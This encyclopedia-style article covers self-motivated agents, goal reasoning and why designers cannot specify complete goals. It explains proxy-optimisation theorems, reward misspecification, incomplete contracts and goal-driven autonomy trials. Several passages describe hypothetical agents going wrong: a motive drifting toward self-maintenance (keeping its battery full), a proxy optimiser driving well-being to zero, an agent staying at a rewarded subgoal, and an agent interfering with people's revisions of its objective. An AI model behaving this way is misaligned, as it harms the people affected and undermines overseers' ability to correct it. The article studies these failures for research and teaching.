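# Self-motivated agents and the difficulty of specifying goals completely

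## What a self-motivated agent is

A self-motivated agent is a program or robot that forms or selects at least some of its own goals while it runs. In most artificial intelligence, by contrast, a person decides what the system should achieve, and the system works out how to achieve it. The field that studies agents able to deliberate about, select and change their goals is called goal reasoning. There is related work in robotics, machine learning and the study of the human mind.

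Much of the interest in self-motivated agents comes from settings where people cannot supervise them closely. For example, a research team that sends an underwater robot to map the seabed cannot steer it or answer its questions for most of the mission, because radio signals barely penetrate seawater. Aha (2018) notes in *Goal Reasoning* that such vehicles may be out of contact for weeks while sensing their surroundings poorly and facing hazards that range from fishing nets to other vessels. If something happens that the team did not foresee, the robot can either keep following its instructions or choose something else to do. Mistakes are expensive. In 2010 the US Navy lost four underwater vehicles, together worth a million dollars, during a training exercise and found them only after an intense search.

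### Basic terms

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, in as much detail as the task requires. For the survey robot, it might include position, depth, heading, battery charge and the parts of the seabed already mapped. The robot's sensors show only some of this, so it works with an estimate of the true state, which researchers call a *belief state*. An *action* is something the agent can do that changes the state, such as travelling to a waypoint or surfacing. A *plan* is a sequence of actions.

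A *goal* is a state of affairs for the agent to bring about, such as a complete map of the region. Some goals instead require the agent to keep something true (stay inside the survey area) or to prevent something (never touch the bottom).

A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens. A reinforcement learning agent adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to make the total of these numbers as large as it can over time. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) gives the example of chess, where the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For the survey robot, designers might award one point for each new square kilometre of map and subtract a hundred for the loss of the vehicle. A reward function can express trade-offs because it can also rank outcomes between success and failure, unlike a goal of the kind above, which is either met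 or not. Amir and colleagues point out that in typical applications a designer specifies both the reward and the description of the state beforehand, so a reinforcement learner is not self-motivated merely because it taught itself how to behave.

A *final goal* is something the agent pursues for its own sake, and a *subgoal* is a step towards another goal. If the survey robot's final goal is a complete map, then surfacing for a satellite position fix is a subgoal, and the robot has no reason to surface for a fix once the map is complete. The distinction matters because a final goal does not lapse when another goal is achieved.

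An agent may also have a *motive* behind its goals, which is more general than a goal. *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1998) illustrates the difference with greed. Greed is not a goal because it does not describe a state of affairs, but it can be an agent's reason for adopting the goal of robbing a bank.

### Planning towards a goal and changing it

A classical planner takes a model of what each action does, an initial state *i* and a goal *g*, and returns a plan that leads from *i* to *g*. Nothing monitors how the plan turns out, and the agent cannot change *g*. Later planners added this monitoring. If the survey robot meets a ridge missing from its charts, it can compute a new route, but its goal is still to finish the same map.

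Changing a goal is different from planning better for the same goal. In a survey in *Goal Reasoning*, a collection of workshop papers edited by Aha, Cox and Muñoz-Avila (2013), Swaroop Vattam and colleagues describe a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew hear of an explosion on a nearby oil rig and switch from catching fish to rescuing the rig's workers, which better planning for the catch would never have led them to do.

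The researcher Michael Cox has put this ability into a formula, which Aha reports:

β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

The function β takes the current state *s* and goal *g* and returns a goal *g*′, which may be the old one or a new one. For the survey robot, β might return "finish the map" while everything is normal and "return to the launch point" when water is leaking into the hull. A planner then works out the actions for *g*′.

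The formula doesn't specify where *g*′ comes from. Aha distinguishes an *assigned goal*, given by a human operator, from a *formulated goal*, which the agent produces itself. Many agents have both. The survey robot starts with an assigned goal and formulates others if it has to. According to Aha, most goal reasoning agents still follow their operator's commands. They consider alternatives only in a fully autonomous mode, for example when the operator is out of reach, and even then only within the limits of what the operator intended.

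Goal reasoning starts from the premise that in complex environments nobody can write a complete *goal function*, a mapping from every state the agent can meet to the goal it should pursue there. If designers could write one, the agent could look up its goal instead of reasoning about which one to pursue.

Paredes and Ruml (2017) dispute that changing goals needs a separate mechanism. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, they argue that it is planning at a higher level of abstraction. In their small grid world, a harvester earns 50 points for each delivery of food. It loses 1 point per move and 10 for sharing a cell with an enemy. In one run, the harvester was heading for food at position 7 when it came across food at position 4 and turned back to base. The program had no goal reasoner, only a planner that kept choosing the action with the best expected reward, but an observer might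 say that the harvester changed its goal.

Paredes and Ruml are right that much apparent goal change looks like this. Reaching position 7 was always a subgoal, and the points system never changed. But the designers had to decide that food adds 50 points and an enemy subtracts 10. The result shows that an agent can switch subgoals without a separate module for doing so. It does not establish what the agent should do when the designers' scoring does not fit the situation.

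### Four degrees of self-motivation

As the harvester example suggests, agents that seem to pick their own goals may be doing quite different things. We can distinguish four degrees of self-motivation by how much people fix in advance.

In the first degree of self-motivation, people supply the final goal and the agent chooses the subgoals. The survey robot might map the deepest part first, while its battery is full. Ordinary planners can do this too, so "self-motivated" is a loose description of an agent at this level.

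At the second degree the agent chooses among goals that its designers supplied. The survey robot might carry a short list (map the region, retreat to a safe point, return to the launch point) with rules for when to pursue each. Vattam and colleagues call direct links between state variables and goals the most straightforward method of generating goals, and give the example of a fuel warning light that triggers a goal to refuel. Luck and d'Inverno describe a more flexible version. Their agent holds a store of known goals and a set of motivations, each with a strength. It scores every subset of the store by how far achieving those goals would serve its motivations, given the goals it already has, and adopts the best one. If *G* is its current set of goals and *B* the best-scoring subset, the new set is

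*G*′ = *G* ∪ *B*

Everything in *B* was already in the store, so the agent can combine goals in ways nobody planned but cannot come up with a new goal.

An agent of the third degree can invent new goals under a fixed motive. Suppose the designers give the survey robot the motive of reducing uncertainty about the seabed, without a list of goals. The robot detects unusually warm water and formulates the goal of tracing it to its source. The designers had not thought of that goal, but they chose the motive that made it worth pursuing. The boundary between the second and third degrees is not sharp. For example, Vattam and colleagues describe rules that create a goal to identify each new region a robot detects. The designers wrote the template for these goals but could not have listed the regions in advance.

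At the fourth degree the motive itself changes. A survey robot of this kind might start out working to reduce uncertainty about the seabed and end up working to keep its battery full, whether or not there is anything left to map. By contrast, in Luck and d'Inverno's model hunger grows when the agent goes without food and fades when it feeds, but the range of motivations stays the same. They also report an observation by Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who worked on computational models of the mind, that "a mere subgoal comes to be valued as an end" when the information about why it mattered is lost. The robot first recharged so that it could map the seabed, but if it keeps the goal of recharging and loses the link to the map, recharging becomes an end in itself.

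Most systems that researchers have built stop at the second or third degree. Their designers write the goals or a template for them, or they fix a motive and let a program generate goals that serve it. Few researchers have tried to build agents that revise their own motives, although a motive can change without anyone intending it.

The risks differ by degree, mostly because people can check different things in advance. If an agent chooses only subgoals, people can inspect its final goal before launch, but it may still do harm through its choice of means, such as cutting through a fishing ground to save time. If it chooses from a supplied list, people can read every goal on the list, and the remaining risk is that it picks the wrong one at the wrong moment. If it invents its own goals, people can examine its motive but have to predict what that motive will lead to. If the motive can change,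 even a thorough inspection at launch may be a poor guide to the agent a month later. The degrees are not a simple ranking of danger, since a very capable agent that chooses only subgoals could do far more damage than a weak one that revises its motives.

### Outline of the history

The idea of a self-motivated agent is older than the term. In 1967, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote about motivation as a control on attention. *Why robots will have emotions* (Sloman and Croucher, 1981) describes minds in which "motive-generators" produce new motives that can disturb the processes already under way. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) argues that people have several independent motivators, so no single top-level goal can explain what they do. A machine built the same way may generate more goals than it has time to think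 about. *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy* (Norman, 1997) proposes a mechanism that restricts planning to the few most pressing goals.

Research on cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a whole mind, approached the question through problem solving. In the early 1980s, the architecture Soar already set itself a new subgoal when it reached an impasse. *Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2007) went further and presented INTRO, a system that could generate its own goals independently. Aha credits that work with directly inspiring his group's research.

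These strands came together in a series of workshops. The first, on goal-directed autonomy, took place in Atlanta in July 2010 at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. *Reports of the AAAI 2010 conference workshops* describes its subject as agents that can "self-select their goals" (Aha, Boddy and colleagues, 2010). The Self-Motivated Agents workshop followed at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania in November 2012, and a workshop on goal reasoning in Baltimore in December 2013. In his preface to the Baltimore papers, Aha wrote that the field was at an early stage and had no mature application. Further meetings followed, but their numbering is inconsistent. The organisers of the Goal Reasoning Workshop (2019) called theirs the seventh, but their list of earlier meetings omits the one at Lehigh. The *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop*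 include work on underwater vehicles with long missions, much like the survey robot.

Researchers have never quite settled on terms. Norman wrote of "goal autonomy", and Luck and d'Inverno reserved "autonomous agent" for one that generates goals from motivations. "Self-motivated" is also used for agents that may never represent a goal. Liu and Schubert, in *Incorporating Planning and Reasoning into a Self-Motivated, Communicative Agent*, observe that most research under that label has been about learning which action brings the most reward in each state.

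Researchers in robotics and machine learning developed a parallel line of work on *intrinsic motivation*, a built-in reward for exploring or learning that does not depend on any outside task. The term comes from psychology, where researchers in the 1950s were trying to explain why animals and people explore with nothing obvious to gain. Jürgen Schmidhuber built early computational models of curiosity in the early 1990s, and in the 2000s other researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning and to robots that learn somewhat as infants do. One branch of this work produced autotelic agents, which set their own goals and practise achieving them.

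Since 2023, developers have also built agents around large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A user typically states the goal in a sentence or two and the model works out the subgoals, which is self-motivation of the first degree. In some research systems, the model also proposes the tasks.

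## Why designers cannot specify the right goal for every state

Aha writes the complete goal function as

*F*: *S* → *G*

where *S* is the set of situations the agent can encounter and *G* is the set of goals it could pursue. Goal reasoning has a purpose only where nobody can supply this function in full.

Designers can easily write a goal function that covers every state, but it is hard to get the goal right in each one. The right goal is the one the designers would choose if they were present and understood the situation. "Map the seabed, whatever happens" gives a survey robot a goal in every state it will ever meet, but it is the wrong goal when water is leaking into the hull. Aha assumes that designers cannot specify the right goals in advance and does not try to prove it, so the assumption is worth examining.

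### What makes an environment complex

Aha lists seven properties that distinguish simple environments from complex ones. The last column below applies them to the survey robot.

| Property | Simple | Complex | Survey robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator availability | Constant | Intermittent or none | Out of contact for weeks |
| Goal model | Complete | Partial | Goals for foreseen situations only |
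| Accessibility (how much of the state the agent can observe) | Full | Partial | Sonar shows part of the surroundings |
| Updates | Static | Dynamic | Vessels arrive while the robot is planning |
| Action effects | Discrete | Continuous | Depth and heading vary smoothly |
| Action outcomes | Deterministic | Random | A current may push the robot off course |
| Agents | One | Several | Fishing boats share the area |

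Aha considers operator availability and the goal model especially relevant. An operator who is always available could control the agent continuously, so the agent would not need to control itself. The entry for the goal model restates the premise, since calling an environment complex because its goal model is partial does not explain why the model is partial.

If actions have continuous effects, the number of states is unlimited and no list can cover them. Random outcomes and other agents make it hard to shorten the list, because designers cannot rule out states that the plan was never supposed to reach. Partial accessibility is a problem even with a perfect goal function, because the robot has to identify its state before it can look up the goal. If it is 70% confident that the hull is dry and 30% confident that it is leaking, a table with one entry for each case does not determine what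 it should do.

### Counting the states

The simplest argument for the premise is that there are too many states. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, used a simulator that trains US Navy officers in anti-submarine warfare. Their agent describes each decision problem with 40 to 70 *literals*, which are simple statements such as "there are signs of a storm" or "helicopter 1 is at x-coordinate 35". If each literal could be true or false independently of the others, the number of combinations would run from

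2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² to 2⁷⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹

Even for the smaller number, a designer who assigned one goal per second would need about 35,000 years.

These figures are only illustrative. The literals are not independent, since a helicopter cannot be in two places at once. Besides the state itself, they include the agent's record of what surprised it and its explanation of the surprise.

A more serious problem with the argument is that nobody would write a goal function one state at a time. Powell and colleagues report that one to five literals are typically enough to identify when a goal applies. For example, "if there are signs of a storm, shelter the ship" is a rule with one condition. If there are 40 literals, a rule with five conditions sets the goal for 2³⁵ combinations of them, or about 34 billion. Similarly, chess has far more positions than anyone could list, but a player's final goal is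 the same in all of them.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies the argument from size to *utility functions*, which assign a value to every outcome. No physically possible computer could map and evaluate every possibility, so the paper concludes that specifying a mathematically complete utility function is impossible. But this does not follow from the size of the task alone, because a rule such as "one point per square kilometre mapped" gives every outcome a value without anyone evaluating each one.

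Experts wrote the rules by hand for an earlier version of the agent in the naval simulator. A later version that learned its rules from an expert reached 90% of the earlier one's performance within 15 practice runs. However, the two scenarios contained a limited range of events: submarines, mines and a ship in distress in one, and a storm, an iceberg and a sinking vessel in the other. The result suggests that short rules can cover an enormous number of states if designers know what kinds of event to expect.

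### Where short rules fail

Designers can only write rules for situations they have thought of, and they often do not know what to expect. Suppose the survey robot's state description covers position, depth, heading, battery charge and mapped area, and it comes across a diver trapped in a net. None of the listed quantities has changed, so the goal function still returns "map the region", with no blank entry to show that something is wrong. Powell and colleagues point out that new objects can appear in their simulator, and that the agent with hand-written rules could not respond to situations its rules did not cover.

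It can also be hard to tell which features matter. There are about 13 million ways to choose between one and five literals out of 70, and only a few of them make sensible conditions for a rule. In examples from Powell and colleagues, an agent might seek shelter from a storm partly because a helicopter is at certain coordinates, which has nothing to do with the danger. Or it might learn to resume a cargo delivery once a storm has passed, and keep delivering when a nearby ship asks for help. A person writing rules by hand could as easily make the second mistake. A rule that covers 34 billion combinations has to be right for every one, including any that call for an exception.

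Even good rules can conflict. If there are signs of a storm and another ship is sinking, the agent should seek shelter under one rule and attempt a rescue under another. Twenty rules make 190 pairs that might clash. The agent in the naval simulator attaches a fixed level of importance to each goal it stores, which settles every clash. But the right answer may depend on how severe the storm is, how far away the ship is and how many people are on board, none of which a fixed ranking takes into account.

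### Why a reward function does not solve the problem

A reward function can deal with both the number of states and the conflicts between goals, but only if the designers include everything that matters. Under the survey robot's scoring, for example, losing the vehicle cancels out a hundred square kilometres of map, so the robot should accept a 1% risk of loss whenever the extra map is larger than one square kilometre. The designers do not have to consider each risk separately. But if they forget to include coral, the robot loses no points for ploughing through a reef to save time.

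*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this kind of omission mathematically. In its model, a state consists of *L* attributes, and people's utility *U*(*s*) increases with each of them. A state is physically possible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also increases with every attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value, *bᵢ*. The designers give a robot a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want, that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes. The robot then keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

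If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy the system optimises. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the system starts with high diversity and well-being. The numbers below show one path the optimisation could take.

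| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the proxy works well, and utility rises from 16 to 20, but then the two diverge. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and lowers diversity and well-being by one point each.

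The overall loss here is modest because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns cases where they can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of utility *u*, the states that are both possible and worth at least *u* form a *compact* (closed and bounded) set. Roughly speaking, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any level *u*, however low, there is a threshold *B* such that if the omitted attribute can fall below *B*, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to *u* or less. The converse also holds, so harm is not guaranteed without compactness. Diminishing returns help to satisfy the condition, because each further gain in the proxy is then worth less relative to the resulting loss in other attributes.

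The theorem does not imply that every incomplete objective is harmful in practice. If mapping the seabed and protecting the reef did not compete, leaving the reef out of the objective would do no damage. The theorem also describes optimisation that continues indefinitely, so a weaker agent might stop near the second row of the table, where optimising the proxy has done people a lot of good.

### When the objective is nearly right

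Designers can include every attribute in a goal and still get the goal wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports an objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out, then shows that proxies that mention everything but oversimplify can fail too. In its example, a restaurant's purchasing agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the agent weighs them differently from the owner, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

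Cross and colleagues also show that a single wrong value can lead an agent to choose the worst state. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. People give a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. If the agent's values match theirs in the other three states but it gives the crash a value of 1, it will choose the crash. In Cross and colleagues' finite model, if people rate no state as perfect, one wrong value is enough to make such a failure possible, regardless of the number of states.

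Errors in a reward function are more dangerous than errors in a lookup table. A wrong table entry does harm only if that state happens to arise, but a capable agent will steer towards a state whose reward is set too high. However, Cross and colleagues prove only that disastrous proxies exist. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the training requirements are strict.

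A small reward for a subgoal can also cause large errors. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward *M* for reaching its final goal, then spends a long time in an ordinary state. Suppose the designers also give it *M*/20 for being at an intermediate step. When *M* is large and the agent takes long enough to leave the ordinary state, it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate step forever. The survey robot might similarly stay at its charging station if its designers gave it a small bonus for charging.

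Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe reward function would have to contain. They consider a very capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes, whether people wrote the reward by hand or a program learned it from data. In simplified notation, their lower bound is

*I* ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V* ‖ *ε*)

Here *I* is the number of bits about people's true preferences that the reward must contain, and *p* is the highest average probability with which the agent could bring about any particular outcome. Value below *V* counts as catastrophic, and *ε* is roughly the value the agent would produce by maximising an arbitrary reward. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ and grows as *ε* approaches zero. The bound is high when *p* is low because most of the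 safe outcomes a designer might identify turn out to be unattainable, so the reward has to identify many alternatives.

The bound depends heavily on the inputs. With *V* = 0.5 and both *ε* and *p* at one in a million, it is about nine million bits, or roughly a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

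Their theorem also assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, which resembles the mistake of counting states one by one. People who do not want a diver to drown in a strong current do not want it in a weak one either. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, but they still treat the groups as independent. The bound is therefore a good reason to doubt that designers can fix failures one at a time, but a weaker reason to doubt that a compact description of human preferences would be enough.

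### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades. A *complete contingent contract* would specify the reward a person receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts almost never do this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement lists no exceptions, but neither side means to require delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

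Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, for reasons similar to those that make contracts incomplete. People fail to foresee every circumstance, and drafting terms for the ones they do foresee takes time and money. Some terms are useless because no court could verify whether a party had kept them, just as nobody knows how to train a system on some objectives. Parties also leave gaps deliberately if they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate.

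The economic research also suggests that adding measurable terms to a reward can worsen the results. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a strong reward for speed may undermine cooperation with other drivers. Designers may therefore do better to weaken the reward for speed, even though speed is easy to measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the same economic theory to the relationship between AI designers and their agents.

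People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and social norms fill many of the gaps. Suppose a company hires someone to carry boxes across a room, and a vase is in the way. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker walks around it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Telling the robot never to break anything would not be enough, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, which might justify breaking the vase. But if the vase is sacred to those patients, breaking it might still be wrong.

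Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing all of a community's norms into a machine as impossible as writing a complete contract. Instead, they want agents that can work out what the surrounding norms require, as a worker does. But a worker who breaks the vase may feel guilty or lose the job, and a robot faces nothing comparable unless its designers arrange it.

### Rules, judgment and learned preferences

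One reply is that designers should give the agent general principles and let it apply them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, takes this approach in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the values and conduct it wants from Claude. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good judgment, on the grounds that rules often don't cover situations that their writers didn't foresee and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder for manipulative users to get around. The constitution therefore keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons that could cause mass casualties.

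Judgment has an advantage over fixed rules when something unforeseen happens. "Protect human life" applies to the trapped diver even if nobody had divers in mind. But the designers still have to produce an agent that interprets the principle correctly and weighs it sensibly against others. People can read a list of rules before launch, but they can assess judgment only by testing it on a sample of situations. It therefore makes sense to keep firm rules for a few extreme cases, where a mistake does the most harm and an exception is least likely to be justified.

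Another reply is that the agent could learn what people want. Developers commonly train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and a program can infer a person's preferences from how they act. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that AI systems should treat human values as uncertain, because assuming that an objective is fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. In *assistance games*, which formalise this idea, the system cooperates with a person while having incomplete information about what that person prefers.

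This saves designers from stating every preference in advance, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that behaviour reveals only part of people's intentions and values. For example, an operator who always sends the survey robot along the coast may care most about coastal maps, or may wrongly believe that deep water is dangerous. Both explanations fit the operator's behaviour, but they call for different goals when the robot reaches a deep, safe channel. An agent that stays uncertain can avoid committing to the wrong explanation, but it still needs some way to act before the uncertainty is resolved.

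### Asking people and revising the objective

An uncertain agent could ask a person, which works well if someone is available and the agent recognises that it needs help. The survey robot may meet neither condition, since it is out of contact for weeks and its state description does not include the diver. In the naval simulator, the learning agent asked about 11 questions on average in one scenario and 27 in the other. When the expert answered questions but never volunteered corrections, an early misunderstanding could persist and sometimes led to catastrophic failure.

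People could also revise the objective as circumstances change. *The Specification Trap* (2025) locates the weakness of specified values in closure, meaning that designers fix them once and for all. It does not reject specification as such. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how revision could work in their model. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(∂*U*/∂*sᵢ*) / (∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*)

which is the gain in utility per unit of resources spent on it. The designers put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, let the agent work for a while and then choose again.

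In the recommendation example, the right proxy changes as the attributes change. Each attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is right. The sensitivities are equal once all four attributes reach 5. By the third row of the table, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivities, so the system should improve them instead.

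Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, under strong assumptions, that this procedure keeps increasing utility until the leading sensitivities become equal. The agent must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or interfere with the revisions. People must also know which attributes currently matter most. If the agent may waste resources, the only guaranteed protection in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Stopping the agent from affecting anything outside its objective also works in the model, but it requires the agent to avoid disturbing a large set of things that nobody has listed.

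Marklund and colleagues suggest limiting the agent's capabilities instead, for example by keeping its behaviour close to that of an earlier system. They prove that even a reward with very little information about people's preferences can then improve on the starting point, although the agent achieves less than a more capable one might.

### Whether the agent should fill the gap itself

Most of these remedies depend on people being available, but an agent working alone does not necessarily have to choose its own goals. If the survey robot reaches a state its designers did not foresee, it could surface, send a signal and wait. Designers can supply a safe default like this, or keep the robot in waters they understand, without knowing the right goal for every state. Some agents cannot stop and wait (an aircraft has to land somewhere), but even then a modest fallback may be better than a new goal.

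An agent that chooses its own goals needs a basis for choosing them, and its designers face the same difficulty in specifying that basis. Suppose they replace the goal of mapping the seabed with the motive of reducing uncertainty about it. The new motive leaves out the reef and the diver just as the old goal did. If the robot pursues this motive hard enough, the argument about omitted attributes applies to it under the same conditions. Agents that revise their own objectives also need a standard for deciding which revisions are improvements.

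The robot does have information that its designers lacked. They had to prepare for every possible leak, while the robot has to deal only with the one that occurs, using current readings of its depth, battery and distance from the launch point. This is the best argument for letting it choose its own goals, but it applies only if the robot can use the information to pick goals that its designers would endorse. Aha warns that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained", and adds that it is useful only when agents meet situations that warrant a change of goal. A research team would therefore need to compare the robot's choices with a simple default, such as surfacing and waiting, in situations that nobody used to design either one.

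## Forming a new goal when events defy expectations

One way to let an agent choose its own goals is to allow the choice only when something unexpected happens. The survey robot would keep mapping as long as events went to plan. It would consider a new goal only after a *discrepancy*, a mismatch between what its plan led it to expect and what it observes. Researchers call this approach *goal-driven autonomy*. In 2010, *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, by Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, introduced ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), an agent that worked this way.

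### The four steps

Goal-driven autonomy starts with an ordinary planner. The planner receives the current state *s*, a goal *g* and a model of the environment, and returns a plan together with a list of expectations:

π = ⟨*a*₁, …, *aₙ*⟩ and χ = ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩

The expectation χᵢ describes the state that should follow action *aᵢ*. If the survey robot's first action is to travel to a waypoint, χ₁ might be that it is within a few metres of the waypoint with 95% of its battery left. While carrying out the plan, the robot goes through four steps, which Aha defines by their inputs and outputs.

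| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a discrepancy | Expectation χᵢ and what the agent observes after *aᵢ* | Discrepancy *d* |
| Explain it | States before and after the action, and *d* | Explanation *e* |
| Formulate a goal | *d*, *e* and the new state | Goal *g*′ |
| Manage the goals | *g*′ and the goals already pending | Updated list and the next goal to plan for |

Most of the time, the first step finds no discrepancy and the agent carries on. If it does find one, the cause may turn out to be harmless, and then the third step produces no goal. A new goal does not always replace the current one, because the fourth step can leave the new goal pending while the agent pursues something more urgent.

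Cox's function β, which takes a state and a goal and returns a possibly new goal, covers this whole process at once. The four steps describe the process in more detail but do not prescribe an algorithm for any part of it.

### An encounter at sea

Wilson, McMahon and colleagues (2018) installed a goal-driven agent on a real 19-kilogram underwater vehicle and tested it in Chesapeake Bay. The vehicle's assigned goals were to reach a starting point, survey a region and return to the launch point. The agent's description of the state included the vehicle's location, depth, speed and heading, and whether the sonar was picking up engine noise or *active pings*, the pulses a vessel sends out when searching for something underwater.

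During its mission the vehicle detected engine noise. Its plan had not predicted any, so the first step produced a discrepancy, and the second step attributed the noise to a vessel within range. No rule connected the presence of a vessel alone to a new goal, so the vehicle continued its survey.

In some trials the vessel also sent pings. The agent then inferred that the vessel was hostile, and a rule produced the high-priority goal of reaching a safe point. The goal manager ranked this above the survey, the planner found a route, and the vehicle retreated to the safe point and circled there. When the pings stopped, the agent concluded that no hostile vessel remained in the area, returned to its earlier goal and completed the mission.

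Aha reports that the vehicle responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials at sea, half of which involved a hostile vessel. The trials show that the four steps can run on the modest computer of a small underwater vehicle. Wilson and colleagues call the work preliminary. Calm water made the sea trials easier, as did using a computer to simulate the surface vessel and its sonar signals. Six trials are also very few. A vehicle that handled only 61% of such encounters correctly would still get all six right about one time in 20.

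More importantly, the researchers wrote the retreat rule by hand and defined retreat as the correct response, so they tested whether the vehicle would follow the rule, not whether the rule was good. A fishing boat using sonar to find fish could trigger the same retreat, while a hostile vessel that only listened would not.

### Deciding what to expect

An agent will miss important changes if it checks too little and keep raising false alarms if it checks too much. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) compares several kinds of expectation. In one example, an agent has to switch on some beacons, and an opponent switches one off after the agent has moved on. In another, unexpected mud appears away from the agent's route. The table applies four kinds of expectation to both examples.

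| Expectation | What the agent checks | Notices the beacon? | Ignores the mud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Effects of the last action and requirements of the next one | No | Yes |
| State | Everything the plan predicted about the current state | Yes | No |
| Informed | Combined effects of all the actions so far | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Everything the rest of the plan needs to reach the goal | Yes | Yes |

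To calculate regression expectations, the agent works backwards from the goal. If *regᵢ* is the set of conditions that must hold after action *i*, the set that must hold before it is

*regᵢ₋₁* = (*regᵢ* − *addᵢ*) ∪ *preᵢ*

Here *addᵢ* is what the action makes true and *preᵢ* is what it requires. Suppose the survey robot's goal is to have the region mapped and the hull intact. Its last action, the survey, makes "region mapped" true and requires the robot to be at the starting point with at least 30% of its battery. Before the survey, the robot needs to check only its position, its charge and its hull. This method requires a complete plan and an explicit goal, which agents that plan as they go may not have.

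State expectations are probably the most common kind in goal reasoning, even though they cause unnecessary alarms. Informed and regression expectations would have been a poor choice for the vehicle in Chesapeake Bay, although they look better in the table. A hostile vessel's pings do not undo anything the vehicle has done or stop it from finishing the survey, so an agent with either kind of expectation would ignore them unless its designers had listed the absence of pings as a requirement. The vehicle noticed the pings because it compared its whole state description with the predicted one. To limit false alarms, its planner predicted a range of acceptable values for noisy measurements such as position.

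Checking everything in the state description does not help an agent detect things the description leaves out, such as the diver trapped in a net. Some discrepancies also call for no new goal, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe identifying them as an open problem.

### Explaining what went wrong

An explanation is useful because the same observation can call for different goals. In the workshop collection that Aha co-edited, Robert Bobrow and colleagues describe a simulated driver whose car hits a patch of ice while turning at a junction. One version of the driver keeps the goal of following its route. When the car fails to turn, this driver turns the wheel further and crashes into a building on the far corner.

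The other version suspends its route and switches to the safety goals of regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction the car is moving and brakes. The car misses the turn but stops beyond the ice, and the driver plans a new route to its destination. It also identifies the ice as what was new in the situation, adds ice to its list of road hazards and drives around the next patch.

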